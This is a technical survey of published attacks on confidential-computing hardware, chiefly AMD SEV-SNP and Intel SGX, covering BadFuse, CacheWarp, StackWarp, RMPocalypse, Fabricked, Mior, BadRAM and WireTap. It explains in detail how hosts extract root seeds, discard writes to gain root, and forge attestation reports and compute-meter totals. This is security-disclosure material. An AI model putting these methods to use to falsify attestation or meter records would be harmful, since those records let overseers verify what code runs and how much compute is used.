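After the boot ROM loads the root seed, a hardware lock stops firmware from reading it again, and any attempt returns zeros until the next power cycle. However, Shen and Qin found that the bootloader could still write to the fuses that hold the seed. It could do so through the same mechanism that AMD's firmware uses to burn fuses when server makers tie a processor to their own motherboards. The researchers found two ways to use this mechanism and named the attack BadFuse.

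One way to obtain the root seed uses an undocumented option. The boot ROM accepts a public key in place of AMD's if a certain group of fuses contains that key's hash. An attacker can burn in the hash of their own key and sign a bootloader with version number 255 to receive the seed, as in the glitch attack.

The other way recovers the seed one bit at a time. Burning can change a fuse from 0 to 1 but never back, and burning a 1 again does no harm. The attacker burns the first bit, restarts the machine and checks whether its signing key has changed. If it has, the bit was 0; otherwise it was already 1. Repeating this for all 256 bits reveals the whole seed, which would take about 21 hours at five minutes per restart.

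The second method overwrites the seed with ones, so the chip then derives keys that do not match AMD's certificates. But the attacker still has the original seed and can sign valid reports anywhere. AMD had designed error-correcting codes and a checksum that would have exposed tampering with the seed, but they were switched off on Milan.

Using both attacks, a host operator can extract the seed from a Milan server without opening it, then sign reports for any firmware version, including versions AMD has not released. A report can therefore list SEV firmware 24 for a machine that still accepts forged microcode. Some cloud companies sign with their own key, but it is probably no safer, because AMD delivers it to the chip protected by the version-bound key.

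### AMD's response and the newer generations

Shen and Qin reported MilanLaunchy on 6 January 2026. AMD first planned to publish on 24 February, then asked for a delay until 12 May because the flaw also affected some of its Threadripper PRO workstation processors. In *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), AMD calls it a "legacy attack" that it dealt with in 2021, and says it is impossible on firmware from MilanPI 1.0.0.3 onwards. The 2021 database entry lists 1.0.0.4, one release later, as the first safe version. Neither version protects against a malicious host, because the host chooses which firmware to install.

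The researchers reported BadFuse on 8 April. On 29 April AMD replied that its expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary on this ticket", because an attacker must first use MilanLaunchy, which relies on a flaw that was already public. The attack does need both steps, but AMD introduced version-bound keys so that an attacker who can run old, vulnerable firmware gains nothing against current versions, and BadFuse removes that protection. AMD can't restore it by issuing new keys, because it would have to derive them from the same seed.

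A verifier can still reject all Milan processors. It can identify them because each chip's certificate leads back to one for its whole product family, as IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service* explains. However, this would also reject every Milan server that has not been compromised.

MilanLaunchy is a risk even for owners who don't use SEV-SNP. A supplier could hide code in the secure processor of a server or workstation, and the machine would still start normally. Shen and Qin recommend rewriting the flash chip with official firmware, and AMD advises Threadripper PRO owners to turn on protections against unauthorized changes to it.

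Shen and Qin list the Zen 1, Zen 4 and Zen 5 firmware checks as not vulnerable to MilanLaunchy. On Zen 1, the signature covers the decrypted firmware. On Zen 4 and Zen 5, it covers the encrypted file, but the check also compares a hash of the decrypted firmware with one in the signed header. The researchers demonstrated BadFuse only on Milan, so it is unknown whether the fuses in later chips can be written. To write them, an attacker would first need another way to run code on the secure processor.

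AMD's August 2026 bulletin, *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, says that someone with physical access might have been able to run code on the secure processors of the newer Milan, Genoa and Turin chips. AMD considers the attack outside SEV-SNP's threat model but released fixes anyway, most of them in late 2025, and thanked Shen for reporting it. The bulletin does not say whether the attack exposes the root seed. On Milan, AMD did not raise the bootloader's version number with the fix, so verifiers have to check a separate platform information bit.

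## CacheWarp and StackWarp: corrupting a confidential virtual machine from software (2023–2026)

CacheWarp and StackWarp make the main processor compute wrong results inside a running confidential virtual machine, whereas MilanLaunchy and BadFuse subvert AMD's secure processor. The attacker needs administrator rights on the host, but doesn't have to change the voltage or touch the hardware. Ruiyi Zhang of CISPA, a German research center for computer security, discovered both attacks with colleagues.

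### CacheWarp: discarding the latest writes

When a program writes a value, the processor first stores it in the cache and copies it to main memory later. Until then, main memory still holds the old value. An instruction called INVD empties the caches without copying anything back, so recent writes are lost. AMD's processors normally replace it with a version that copies the data first, but an administrator can turn this replacement off.

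Zhang, Gerlach and colleagues, in *CacheWarp*, showed that INVD also discards writes made by a protected virtual machine. The attack works as follows:

1. The host interrupts the virtual machine shortly before the write it wants to undo, and copies everything in the cache to main memory.
2. It lets the virtual machine run until it has written the new value, then interrupts it again.
3. It pushes all other recent data out to main memory, so that only the unwanted write remains in the cache, and runs INVD.
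4. The virtual machine resumes and reads the old value.

The host can't discard everything in the third step. The processor saves the virtual machine's registers at every interruption and verifies a checksum over them before resuming, so discarding the saved registers would crash the virtual machine.

SEV-SNP's other checks do not detect the attack. The Reverse Map Table stops the host from writing to the virtual machine's pages, but the attack does not require the host to write to them. The old value decrypts correctly because the virtual machine wrote it to that address. CacheWarp breaks SEV-SNP's rule that a virtual machine must read the value it last wrote.

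The Linux program sudo, which lets authorized users run commands as the administrator, shows how an attacker can use an old value. To identify the user, sudo sets aside memory filled with zeros, gets the user's number from the operating system and writes it there. The administrator's number on Linux is 0, so if the host discards the write, sudo reads 0, treats the user as the administrator and grants full rights without requiring a password. The attacker first needs an ordinary account in the virtual machine.

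An attacker can get such an account by undoing a different kind of write. When a program calls a function, the processor saves the address where the program should continue afterwards. This return address goes on the stack, a region of memory that also holds the function's variables. The next function call often stores its return address in the same place, so discarding that write leaves the previous address there.

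Zhang and colleagues used this to log in through OpenSSH, the usual program for remote access to Linux servers, with a made-up password. OpenSSH calls one function to fetch the stored hash of the real password and another to hash the password the user typed. The researchers discarded the second function's return address, so it returned to where the first function had returned. OpenSSH then treated the hash of the made-up password as the stored one, hashed the made-up password again, and found that the two hashes matched.

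The login succeeded in all 10 attempts and the sudo attack in 99 of 100, each in under 20 seconds. Both ran on an EPYC 7252, a second-generation server chip that supports SEV-ES but not SEV-SNP. On SEV-ES, the host can see from the ciphertext which of the virtual machine's registers have changed, which helps it find the right instruction. SEV-SNP hides this pattern, but the researchers argued that the host could instead use the processor's performance counters, which count executed instructions and other events.

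They did carry out a third attack on SEV-SNP, using a third-generation EPYC 7313P. It targeted an RSA signature and needed no precise timing. Of 100 attempts at random moments, 28 produced a faulty signature that revealed the private key through the calculation used in Plundervolt. One crashed the system, and 71 had no effect.

Another test resembled an attack on a compute meter. A program in a protected virtual machine repeatedly added one to a number in memory while the host discarded the contents of one of the second-level cache's 1,024 sections at a time. The total fell behind only when the host chose the section that held the number. The researchers ran this test on both SEV-ES and SEV-SNP. A meter attacked this way would continue from an earlier total and report too little, as with VoltPillager's lost additions. A device on the memory bus can also drop writes, but CacheWarp needs only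 software.

The researchers reported CacheWarp to AMD on 25 April 2023. AMD published it on 14 November as CVE-2023-20592, with a microcode patch for third-generation chips. It expected the patch to have no effect on performance. AMD offered no fix for the first and second generations, because SEV and SEV-ES "are not designed to protect guest VM memory integrity". It found no problem in the fourth generation. CacheWarp does not work against Intel's SGX or TDX, because INVD raises an error when SGX is on, and TDX depends on SGX.

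Zhang and colleagues also tried a software defense, a modified compiler that makes programs force each write out to main memory and read it back to check it. The defense stopped the attack but made test programs nearly 200 times slower.

### StackWarp: moving the stack pointer

The processor keeps the address of the top of the stack in a register called the stack pointer. This address changes every time a program stores something on the stack or removes it. A circuit called the stack engine keeps a running total of these changes and applies it later, which avoids a separate addition each time.

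In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues found a flaw in the stack engine by systematic trial and error. They ran test programs in a protected virtual machine on one thread of a processor core and flipped the processor's configuration bits from the other thread. One undocumented bit made functions in the virtual machine return to the wrong place. That bit turns the stack engine on and off for the whole core, and AMD's processors did not synchronize the change properly between the two threads.

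If the host turns the engine off while stack instructions are in progress, the instructions still store their data, but the stack pointer does not move. The engine holds the missing movement until the host turns it back on, then applies it all at once. An attacker can build up this movement with their own program, start the virtual machine on the same thread, and turn the engine on just as the virtual machine's registers load. The virtual machine then resumes with a stack pointer that is too high or too low by an amount the attacker chose. On an EPYC 9124, a single shift could reach 640 bytes.

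If the shift comes just before a function ends, the processor reads the wrong return address. If it comes earlier, the function may read or overwrite the wrong variable. The researchers used these effects in four demonstrations:

| Demonstration | Effect of the shift | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing an RSA-2048 private key | One half of a signature comes out wrong | 49 of 100 |
| Logging in through OpenSSH without the password | A function returns past the password check | 7 of 10 |
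| Gaining administrator rights through sudo | Linux reports the user's number as 0 | 16 of 20 |
| Running code in the Linux kernel | The kernel takes its return addresses from the attacker's data | 10 of 10 |

As with CacheWarp, a single faulty signature was enough to compute the RSA key. An enclave could catch the faulty signature by verifying each one before releasing it, but a host that can make functions return early might be able to skip the verification too.

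In the OpenSSH attack, the function that fetches the stored hash returned directly to the code that acts on the result of the password check. That code treats any nonzero value as success, and it received the address of the hash. For sudo, the host shifted the pointer by 8 bytes for a single instruction while Linux was returning the user's ID, so Linux read a neighboring value, which was 0. Each attack took at most 8 seconds, and failed attempts did not crash the virtual machine, so an attacker could try again. The researchers found the right instruction using performance counters on SEV-SNP, which supports their earlier argument that CacheWarp's login and sudo attacks could work there too.

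The login and sudo attacks ran against SEV-SNP on the EPYC 9124, a fourth-generation server chip. The kernel demonstration is weaker evidence because it ran on a Ryzen 7 PRO 7840U, a laptop processor that the researchers list as lacking the necessary SEV support. It shows that the method works, but not that it works against a protected virtual machine.

### Which machines got the StackWarp fix

The researchers found the synchronization flaw in all eight AMD processors they tested, from Zen 1 to Zen 5. They looked for a similar problem with TDX on an Intel Xeon Gold 6526Y and saw only crashes.

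The StackWarp researchers reported the flaw on 24 March 2025 and published it on 15 January 2026 as CVE-2025-29943. AMD had released microcode for its third-, fourth- and fifth-generation server chips on 14 July 2025. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists full firmware updates for these chips, released between June and December 2025, and fixes for embedded versions from October.

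The same bulletin lists the first two generations as "not affected", although the researchers confirmed the flaw on the second-generation EPYC 7252. The bulletin gives no reason, but AMD probably did this because it defines the flaw as one in SEV-SNP, which those chips lack. These chips get no fix, so they can't be relied on for correct results from a virtual machine whose host may be hostile.

On 27 February 2026, AMD added to its bulletin the minimum microcode versions that customers should require in the attestation report. The minimum for standard third-generation (Milan) chips is 222. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* give 219 as the minimum against EntrySign, the forged-microcode attack, so a verifier that still requires only 219 would accept a Milan server vulnerable to StackWarp. A host that has extracted a Milan chip's root seed with BadFuse can still claim any version.

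Honest operators may also be slow to update. The Debian Linux security tracker's page for CVE-2025-29943 lists the microcode packages in two releases, bookworm and trixie, as vulnerable and shows the fix in a newer release, forky. Operators of the older releases can still get the fix through their server's firmware.

StackWarp works only if the attacker's program and the virtual machine share a core. Zhang told The Hacker News (2026) that operators should consider temporarily disabling hyper-threading for virtual machines that need especially strong integrity. This helps against an intruder, but a dishonest operator can turn hyper-threading back on. An SEV option that keeps the core's other thread idle while the virtual machine runs would be a better safeguard for verifiers, because the attestation report shows whether the option is on. The researchers expected this option to stop StackWarp,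 but could not test it because the standard Linux hypervisor did not yet support it.

Software inside the virtual machine can block part of the attack by using the shadow stack on newer AMD processors, a protected second copy of the return addresses. The processor stops a program if the two copies differ. This would catch the kernel attack, but not the sudo attack, which changes data rather than return addresses.

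### Why AMD and the researchers disagree about severity

AMD scored CacheWarp at 5.3 out of 10 (medium). It scored StackWarp at 3.2 (low) under version 3.1 of the industry-standard Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) and 4.6 (medium) under version 4.0. AMD rated StackWarp's impact as low for integrity and none for confidentiality.

Theobald (2026) writes in *StackWarp*, an article published by CISPA, that the attack makes it possible to take over a virtual machine completely. A host could then read a meter's private key or replace the meter's code without changing the launch measurement. AMD's rating of no impact on confidentiality is hard to reconcile with an attack that extracts a private key.

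Part of the gap arises because CVSS lowers a flaw's score if the attacker must already be an administrator. This makes sense for most software, since the administrator of an ordinary computer can already read and change everything on it. But SEV-SNP is meant to protect customers from an attacker with administrator access.

The impact ratings affect StackWarp's severity score more than the requirement for administrator rights does. Under the CVSS 3.1 formula, removing that requirement would raise the score only from 3.2 to 4.3. Keeping it but rating the impact on confidentiality and integrity as high would raise the score to 7.9, the score that Intel gave Plundervolt.

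AMD may be rating only the direct effect, a misplaced pointer, and not what an attacker can do with it. In its 2020 white paper, AMD argued that integrity attacks do not compromise a virtual machine by themselves, because the result depends on how the software inside uses the wrong data. That would justify a low score if only unusual programs were at risk, but the researchers attacked sudo and OpenSSH, which run on many Linux servers, without needing a bug in either.

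Cloud companies do not follow a single rule for rating severity either. Google Cloud rated EntrySign as high, although exploiting it requires administrator rights on the host. It gave a medium rating to another flaw, which let a malicious hypervisor write into the memory of SEV-SNP virtual machines.

SecurityWeek's *New ‘StackWarp’ Attack Threatens Confidential VMs on AMD Processors* describes a real attack as unlikely because it would typically require a rogue employee of the cloud company or an intruder in its systems. That may reassure a customer of a large cloud company, but not someone who relies on a meter or test harness running on its owner's server.

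## RMPocalypse, Fabricked and Mior: breaking SEV-SNP while the server starts (2025–2026)

CacheWarp and StackWarp got around AMD's Reverse Map Table but left it intact. In 2025 and 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich published attacks that corrupt the table itself. The host interferes while the server is switching on SEV-SNP, so every confidential virtual machine that starts later lacks the table's protection.

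### A table that protects itself

Each entry in the table takes 16 bytes, so a server with 4 TB of memory needs a 16 GB table. This is too big to keep inside the processor, so AMD uses the table's own entries to protect it. The entries for the pages that hold the table mark those pages as belonging to the firmware, and the processor blocks the hypervisor from writing to them.

Since 4,096 bytes of memory need 16 bytes of table, the entry for the page at address *a* is at

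E(a) = B + a/256

where B is the address of the first entry. One entry must therefore describe the very page that contains it. Setting E(a) equal to *a* gives a = 256B/255. If the entries begin at 255 GB, for example, the entry for the page at 256 GB is at 255 + 256/256 = 256 GB.

Schlüter and Shinde (2025), in *RMPocalypse*, call this entry the table's single point of failure. If an attacker changes it so that the page belongs to the hypervisor, the attacker can write to all 256 entries on that page. The other 255 entries describe neighboring pages of the table, so the attacker can make those pages writable too and continue until the whole table is writable. Some layouts, including the one in the example, require a change to one more entry.

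The table can protect itself only once it contains correct entries, which it lacks at start-up. The hypervisor asks the secure processor to fill it in. The secure processor first checks the machine's settings, for instance that no virtual machine is running and that all the main cores agree on where the table is. While the secure processor writes the entries, the table needs some other protection from the host.

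AMD designed two barriers to protect the table while it is being built. The first, in the main cores, should stop them from writing to the table. The second, at the memory controllers, discards any such write that reaches them. When the table is complete, the secure processor removes the second barrier and turns on the normal checks.

### RMPocalypse: a write that waits in the cache

Schlüter and Shinde found that the barrier in the main cores did not work. A core could still write to the table's addresses, and the new value stayed in its cache. The barrier at the memory controllers kept the value out of main memory, but only until the secure processor removed that barrier. The cache then copied the value to memory, overwriting the secure processor's entry. The normal checks did not catch this because a core performs them when a program issues a write, and the attacker's program had issued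 this one earlier.

SEV-SNP takes about a quarter of a second to start. The researchers first noticed the problem when they had a program repeatedly write the number 4 to the start of the table during that time and found the 4 in the table afterwards.

AMD's documentation suggested a different cause, that the secure processor ignores data in the main cores' caches. The researchers tested this on a Zen 3 chip and concluded that it was probably wrong. Writes that bypassed the caches failed, so the barrier at the memory controllers worked. The researchers also cleared the access permissions that each core stores, in case the barrier in the cores needed this to take effect, but the attack still succeeded. By elimination, they concluded that the cores had no active barrier. They could not check why, because the secure processor's operating system is closed source. AMD reproduced the attack and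 attributed it to a race condition, according to a summary on server maker MiTAC Computing's website.

The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and, as The Hacker News (2025) reported, only one 8-byte write. The researchers confirmed the flaw on the EPYC 7313 (Zen 3), 9124 (Zen 4) and 9135 (Zen 5), which together cover every generation with SEV-SNP.

### Debug mode and false attestation

For each confidential virtual machine, the secure processor keeps a page of management data called the context page. It holds the launch measurement and a bit that permits debugging. The secure processor encrypts the page with a key that it generates each time the server starts, but does not attach an authentication code. Only the Reverse Map Table stops the host from overwriting the page.

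In debug mode, the hypervisor can ask the secure processor to decrypt or change any part of a virtual machine's memory. The attestation report shows whether debugging is allowed, so a customer would refuse a virtual machine that started with debugging on. The attacker waits until the customer has checked the report, then uses the corrupted table to make the context page writable.

The attacker cannot choose what the page decrypts to, but does not need to. Changing one encrypted 16-byte block makes it decrypt to an effectively random value, so the debug bit has an even chance of coming out as 1. The attacker asks the secure processor to decrypt some memory, and if it refuses, tries another change. The chance of success within *n* tries is

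1 − (1/2)^n

or 99.9% for ten tries, which take at most 7.2 milliseconds. The virtual machine cannot detect the failed tries, and the attacker can restore the original page afterwards. Google's security team had described this use of debug mode in a review of SEV-SNP several years earlier.

To falsify attestation, the host first starts the software the customer expects and copies the encrypted launch measurement from its context page. It then starts a modified version, with the new context page at the same address so that the old ciphertext decrypts correctly. A virtual machine has to send its request for a report through the hypervisor, which gives the host time to write the copied measurement into the new page. The secure processor then signs a report that describes the expected software, and the customer receives a false report with a valid signature. The attacker has not stolen the attestation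 key and cannot sign reports on other computers.

Schlüter and Shinde also showed two attacks that do not modify the context page. In one, they saved the encrypted registers of a running virtual machine and restored them a few seconds later, which made a program that was counting upward resume from an earlier number. A compute meter could lose recorded work this way, as with CacheWarp.

The other attack inserts the host's own code into the virtual machine. Copying ciphertext from one page to another normally produces garbage, because AMD's encryption depends on the address. But the secure processor has a function that moves a page and re-encrypts it for its new address. The researchers sent the virtual machine a network packet containing their code, used this function to re-encrypt the packet for the address of an operating system page, and overwrote that page with the result. They looked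 up the packet's location from inside the virtual machine, which a real attacker could not do, but earlier work shows that a host can find such pages by observation.

An authentication code tied to each virtual machine would protect the context page from both changes, but a host that can write to the table could still replay registers or memory.

### Fabricked: writes that never arrive

AMD builds its server processors from several pieces of silicon connected by an internal network called Infinity Fabric, which carries each memory request to a memory module or to a device such as a network card. The secure processor sets the routes to memory and locks them before the main cores start. The routes to devices depend on what the server contains, so the motherboard's start-up firmware sets them, then sends the secure processor a request to lock them.

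SEV-SNP treats this firmware as hostile, but Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) found in *FABRICKED* that the secure processor did not check whether the lock was on. They modified the firmware so that it never requested the lock. The server still started normally with SEV-SNP on, and they could change the device routes from Linux.

Device routes did not affect the main cores' access to memory, but for requests from the secure processor, the fabric checked device routes first. Fabricked exploited this with a device route that covered the table's addresses and led to a place where nothing responded. The secure processor wrote the table's entries, the fabric discarded them without an error, and start-up reported success.

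The table in memory stayed as the hypervisor had left it. In AMD's format, an all-zero entry means that the page belongs to the hypervisor without restrictions, so a table of zeros gives the hypervisor access to the table itself. The secure processor checks that the table does not overlap any device route, but it uses a map it built before the researchers changed the routes.

Fabricked requires control of both the hypervisor and the start-up firmware. In 1,006 tests of the debug attack, the researchers never needed more than 21 tries and needed 1.97 on average, close to the two expected if each try has an even chance of success. The false attestation report worked every time.

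They tested only an EPYC 9135, a Zen 5 chip, because they had no Zen 3 or Zen 4 motherboard whose firmware they could replace. They didn't try the attack on rented cloud servers, partly because corrupted firmware could have ruined the machines. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) describes the flaw as affecting some Zen 5 products, but also lists new firmware for Zen 3 and Zen 4.

Some motherboards accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. This may stop an intruder, but it does not protect a customer from the server's owner, because SEV-SNP does not check whether the motherboard has this restriction, and large cloud companies often design their own motherboards.

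### Mior: writes to a graphics card

Mior became public in November 2026. The Hacker News reports that the researchers redirected the secure processor's writes to the memory of a graphics card they controlled. They believe the secure processor reads its entries back to check them. Fabricked's discarded writes would fail such a check, because reading from an address where nothing responds returns only ones, but a graphics card stores the entries and can return them.

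Start-up finished without errors, but part of the real table remained empty, including the entry that protects the table itself. The hypervisor could then rewrite the rest. The researchers switched on debug mode in a virtual machine whose policy prohibited it, then read and changed its memory in all 1,000 attempts. In a separate test, they made a malicious virtual machine's attestation reports describe a harmless one. Both attacks worked even when ciphertext hiding stopped the host from reading encrypted memory.

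An attacker needs control of the hypervisor, the start-up firmware and a device in the server, such as a graphics card. That would be difficult for an intruder to get, but a server's owner controls all three. The researchers again modified the firmware to leave routing settings unlocked. They tested one Zen 5 chip, the EPYC 9135. They consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected but had no test machine from either generation whose firmware they could change.

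### BreakFAST and Staleus

Two other attacks from the ETH Zurich group also misuse the processor's internal network, but neither leaves the Reverse Map Table unfilled. The group calls all three, including Fabricked, "interconnect corruption attacks."

BreakFAST targets the part of Infinity Fabric that holds the settings of the chip's components, including the memory controllers. The secure processor can change all of these settings, but the hypervisor can change only a few. Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *BreakFAST*, rerouted some of the secure processor's ordinary memory writes to a component that passes them on to the settings. Because these writes carried the secure processor's privileges, the hypervisor could use them to change any setting. The researchers turned off the protection that keeps devices out of a virtual machine's memory, then switched on debug mode and falsified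 attestation. The attack requires control of only the hypervisor and succeeded every time on an EPYC 9334 (Zen 4) and an EPYC 9135. AMD (2026) warns that one of the two underlying flaws might let an attacker run code on the secure processor, and rates its severity 8.5 out of 10, compared with 5.9 for Fabricked.

*Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) alters the context page without redirecting memory requests. A setting in the fabric determines whether the secure processor's memory requests take account of newer data in the main cores' caches, and the hypervisor can turn this off. The secure processor then reads outdated data from main memory, and when the main cores' caches later write their contents back, they overwrite what it has written. The attack also needs only the hypervisor, and it worked every time on an EPYC 9124 (Zen 4) and an EPYC 9135.

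### Why one fix did not stop the next attack

| Attack | Reported to AMD | Fix released to server makers | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse | February 2025 | By October 2025 | October 2025 |
| Fabricked | August 2025 | 26 November to 15 December 2025 | April 2026 |
| BreakFAST | September 2025 | 26 November to 15 December 2025 | May 2026 |
| Staleus | September 2025 | 26 November to 15 December 2025 | By August 2026 |
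| Mior | Not published | SEV firmware 12 August 2026, full platform firmware planned for December | November 2026 |

AMD shipped the fixes for Fabricked, BreakFAST and Staleus in the same firmware releases for Zen 4 and Zen 5. Its bulletin on Staleus, *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access*, gives the same release dates for those generations as the bulletins on the other two.

Each attack used a different route to the secure processor's data. RMPocalypse depended on a write from the main cores. Blocking such writes does not stop Fabricked, in which the main cores write nothing to the table and the secure processor's own entries disappear. The Fabricked experiments alone do not prove this, because they used the same SEV firmware version that had been vulnerable to RMPocalypse. AMD's separate fix for Fabricked is better evidence. Mior reports that its flaw is unrelated to Fabricked's and to the fix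 for it, and that its attack also works on firmware from before that fix.

The group's *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* gives a more general explanation. AMD designed Infinity Fabric for servers whose owners trusted their own firmware and hypervisor, and allowed both to configure it. SEV-SNP treats both as hostile, but the secure processor still relies on the network they configure. The settings are spread across dozens of components that affect one another, and the group argues that nobody can test all the combinations.

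Schlüter and colleagues proposed two fixes for Fabricked. The secure processor could confirm that the routes are locked and then rebuild its map of memory, or the fabric could always send the secure processor's memory requests to memory, as it does for the main cores. The change to the fabric would probably have stopped Mior too, but the researchers could not tell whether it would require a new generation of processors.

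These attacks falsify the launch measurement but not the firmware version, so verifiers can still reject unpatched machines, except on Milan, where BadFuse lets a host claim any version. Verifiers have to raise their minimum versions as new attacks appear. For Milan, *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020*, a notice from the server seller Thomas-Krenn, lists security version 27 of the SEV firmware as the fix for RMPocalypse, while AMD requires 29 against Fabricked. For Genoa, verifiers have to require SEV firmware 28 against Fabricked and bootloader version 12 against BreakFAST.

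Until AMD released SEV firmware against Mior in August 2026, even a verifier that always required the newest version would have accepted vulnerable machines.

Researchers have not published a similar attack on Intel's TDX, but they have had less opportunity to look for one. Intel also treats the start-up firmware as hostile, and checks its settings with signed Intel code that runs on the main cores. Schlüter and colleagues could not examine these checks because Intel has not documented them, whereas AMD had published the source code of its SEV firmware. They note that a Google review of TDX found no weakness that malicious start-up firmware could exploit, though the reviewers called the lack of specifications and source code an obstacle.

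## Devices on the memory bus: BadRAM to DDRop (2024–2026)

Fabricked and Mior misdirected data on the network inside AMD's chips. Other attacks target data after it leaves the chip, by reprogramming a memory module or by fitting an interposer between a module and its slot. VoltPillager had already shown, with a $30 board, that attacking a computer's wiring can be cheap. The memory attacks of 2024 to 2026 exploit Intel and AMD's deliberate choice to leave the original SGX's strongest protection out of their server designs.

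### Why server enclaves lack freshness

Classic SGX mixed a counter into the encryption of every block, so the same data never produced the same ciphertext twice. A tree of hashes guarded the counters, but it slowed memory access because the processor had to check a path through it on every read and update that path on every write. Wilke explains that the tree grows taller as it covers more memory, so each access takes longer and uses more of the memory's bandwidth. At classic SGX's ratio of about a quarter, the counters and codes would also take up about 128 GB of a 512 GB protected memory.

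The overhead of the counters and the tree was acceptable while all the enclaves on a machine shared a few hundred megabytes. Intel dropped both in scalable SGX to cover far more memory, and AMD's SEV never had them. Even a plain authentication code slows programs down, as *SecDDR* (2022) points out, because the processor has to fetch extra data from memory to check it. *SecDDR* is one of several academic proposals for protecting against replayed data with less overhead. According to Wilke, manufacturers have not adopted the improved trees that researchers proposed for SGX.

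Deterministic encryption is adequate against a thief who pulls a memory module out of a server and copies it once. It is much weaker against an attacker who can watch the same address repeatedly or keep old data in place.

In the first, an attacker records traffic on the memory bus while an enclave signs a message with ECDSA. The signer needs a secret one-time number *k*. To speed up the arithmetic, the enclave first computes a short table of values that depend only on public numbers, so anyone can work out what the table contains. Suppose the enclave writes the four entries one after another to the same address, and the attacker sees these ciphertexts:

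| Table entry | Ciphertext on the bus |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5e |
| 1 | a1 |
| 2 | 38 |
| 3 | c7 |

The attacker cannot decrypt anything, but can now match each ciphertext to a table entry. Next, the enclave splits *k* into pairs of bits and, for each pair, copies the table entry with that number to the same address. The attacker sees a1, then 38, then c7, so the pairs are 1, 2 and 3. In binary that is 01 10 11, so *k* is 27. As with CrossTalk, anyone who knows *k* can compute the private key from the published signature.

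Constant-time programming does not prevent this. Constant-time code reads every table entry each time so that the addresses reveal nothing, but the value it stores still depends on the secret. Because the encryption depends on the address, an attacker can compare a ciphertext only with others from the same address. The host chooses which physical memory an enclave gets, which makes such comparisons easier to arrange.

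In the second example, the attacker reads nothing and discards one write. An enclave keeps a running total in memory:

| Step | What the enclave does | What memory holds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes 100 | Ciphertext of 100 |
| 2 | Adds 50 and writes 150, but the attacker discards the write | Ciphertext of 100 |
| 3 | Reads the total and gets 100 | Ciphertext of 100 |
| 4 | Adds 30 and writes 130 | Ciphertext of 130 |

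The true total is 180. As with CacheWarp, the old value still decrypts correctly. An authentication code stored next to the data would not help, because the old code still matches the old ciphertext. The processor could detect the stale value only by checking memory against a record the attacker cannot reach, like the root of classic SGX's integrity tree.

### BadRAM: a module with two addresses for every page

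Each memory module has a small chip, called serial presence detect (SPD), on which the manufacturer records the module's size and speed. The server's firmware reads this chip at start-up to find out how much memory the server has. In *BadRAM*, De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025) changed this data so that the module appeared larger than it was. Their equipment cost $10, according to SecurityWeek.

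Suppose a module holds 8 pages but reports 16. The processor now uses four-bit addresses, from 0 to 15. The module needs only three bits and ignores the first bit, so page 3 (0011) and page 11 (1011) refer to the same memory. Such pairs of addresses are called aliases. AMD's Reverse Map Table has a separate entry for each address. If a confidential virtual machine owns page 3 and the hypervisor owns page 11, the hypervisor is allowed to write to page 11, and the write changes page 3.

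On SEV-SNP this gave the host back the write access that the table had taken away. It could save the ciphertext of any page and restore it later. The researchers forged attestation reports by replaying an encrypted launch measurement, much as Schlüter and Shinde later did with RMPocalypse. SGX and TDX resisted the attack because they check for aliases at start-up.

The attacker normally needs brief physical access to the module once, but sometimes software access is enough. Security Boulevard's *AMD Chip VM Memory Protections Broken by BadRAM* (2024) quotes the researchers as saying that an administrator could rewrite the chip from software if the manufacturer had not locked it. Some manufacturers deliberately leave it unlocked so that gamers can control the colored lights on their memory modules. Compromised start-up firmware could also make physical access unnecessary, because the firmware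 sets up the memory.

AMD rated the flaw 5.3 out of 10, the same as CacheWarp. According to ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data*, AMD preferred to describe it as a problem in how memory makers build their modules. AMD still released firmware that checks for aliases when the server starts.

### Battering RAM: aliases after start-up

Battering RAM, which researchers from Leuven and Birmingham made public in 2025, evades start-up checks for aliases by creating them only once the server is running. It uses an interposer, a board that cost $50, which passes every signal through unchanged while the server starts. Afterwards, on command, the interposer creates aliases by changing the address signals on their way to the memory module. The board works only with DDR4, the older of the two kinds of memory in today's servers.

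Intel's scalable SGX was affected more severely than AMD's SEV-SNP. Scalable SGX encrypts all enclaves' memory with the same key, so data that one enclave writes to an address also decrypts correctly for any other enclave that occupies that address. The host can divert a victim's data to an alias, assign the original address to its own enclave, and have that enclave read the data. Intel acknowledged that the researchers gained arbitrary read and write access to SGX memory, and that an attacker could use this access to steal attestation keys.

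SEV-SNP gives each virtual machine its own key, so the same method would produce meaningless data. But a host can still replay a machine's old ciphertext at the same address, so Battering RAM made the BadRAM attack work again on systems with AMD's new firmware. The researchers reported their work to the vendors in February 2025, according to SecurityWeek.

### WireTap: building the dictionary on DDR4

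Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue published WireTap at about the same time. Their interposer copies the signals on the bus, without changing them, to a logic analyzer, which records digital traffic. The attacker then builds a dictionary of ciphertexts, as in the first toy example. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the equipment cost less than $1,000, most of it second-hand.

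The researchers extracted an SGX server's attestation key, which belonged to Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), the scheme Intel now uses in data centers. Under DCAP, each chip has its own Provisioning Certification Key, for which Intel issues a certificate. An Intel enclave uses that key to sign the attestation key, which signs the reports. A verifier follows this chain back to Intel. Unlike the old group signatures, the chain identifies the chip, but that helps only if the verifier checks which chip it is dealing with.

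Several blockchain networks let anyone add a server, wherever it is, if it can produce a valid attestation. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review on an Ethereum research forum, reports that the WireTap attack was demonstrated against four such networks. The researchers used a forged attestation to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that uses SGX to keep contracts private, and received the secret that the nodes share.

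Both 2025 attacks on DDR4 concerned Intel's third-generation Xeon servers, and one could still hope that newer machines were safe.

### TEE.fail: stealing Intel's keys on DDR5

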